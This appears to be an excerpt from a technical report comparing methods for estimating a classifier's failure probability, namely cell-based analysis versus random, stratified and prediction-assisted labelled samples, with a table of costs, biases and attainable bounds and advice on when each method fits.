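| Approach | Human labels | Computing | Main sources of bias | Smallest failure probability it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Those already collected | 42 minutes for the Siemens square, 47 hours for 25,000 CIFAR-10 regions | Wrong votes, unrealistic noise, wrong weights | Unknown without an outside check |
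| Random sample | About $3/p$ to support a claim of $p$ | One run per input | Unrepresentative log, wrong labels | About $3/n$ |
| Stratified or importance sample | Fewer if mistakes are predictable | A risk score for every logged input | As for a random sample, plus any region with no chance of selection | About $3/m$, plus the failures found elsewhere |
| Random sample with predictions | Fewer by up to recall × precision | A prediction for every logged input | As for a random sample | About $3/n$ |

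The cell-based method can produce much lower figures than a labelled sample, but it has more ways to be wrong.

When a log of real inputs exists and labels are cheap, labelling a sample is better for claims of failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Stratifying the sample by confidence also makes sense if the most confident group still gets a large share of the labels. Using cells is easier to justify when each label requires a biopsy, or when inputs have only a few coordinates and the assessor has an independent way to label the empty cells.
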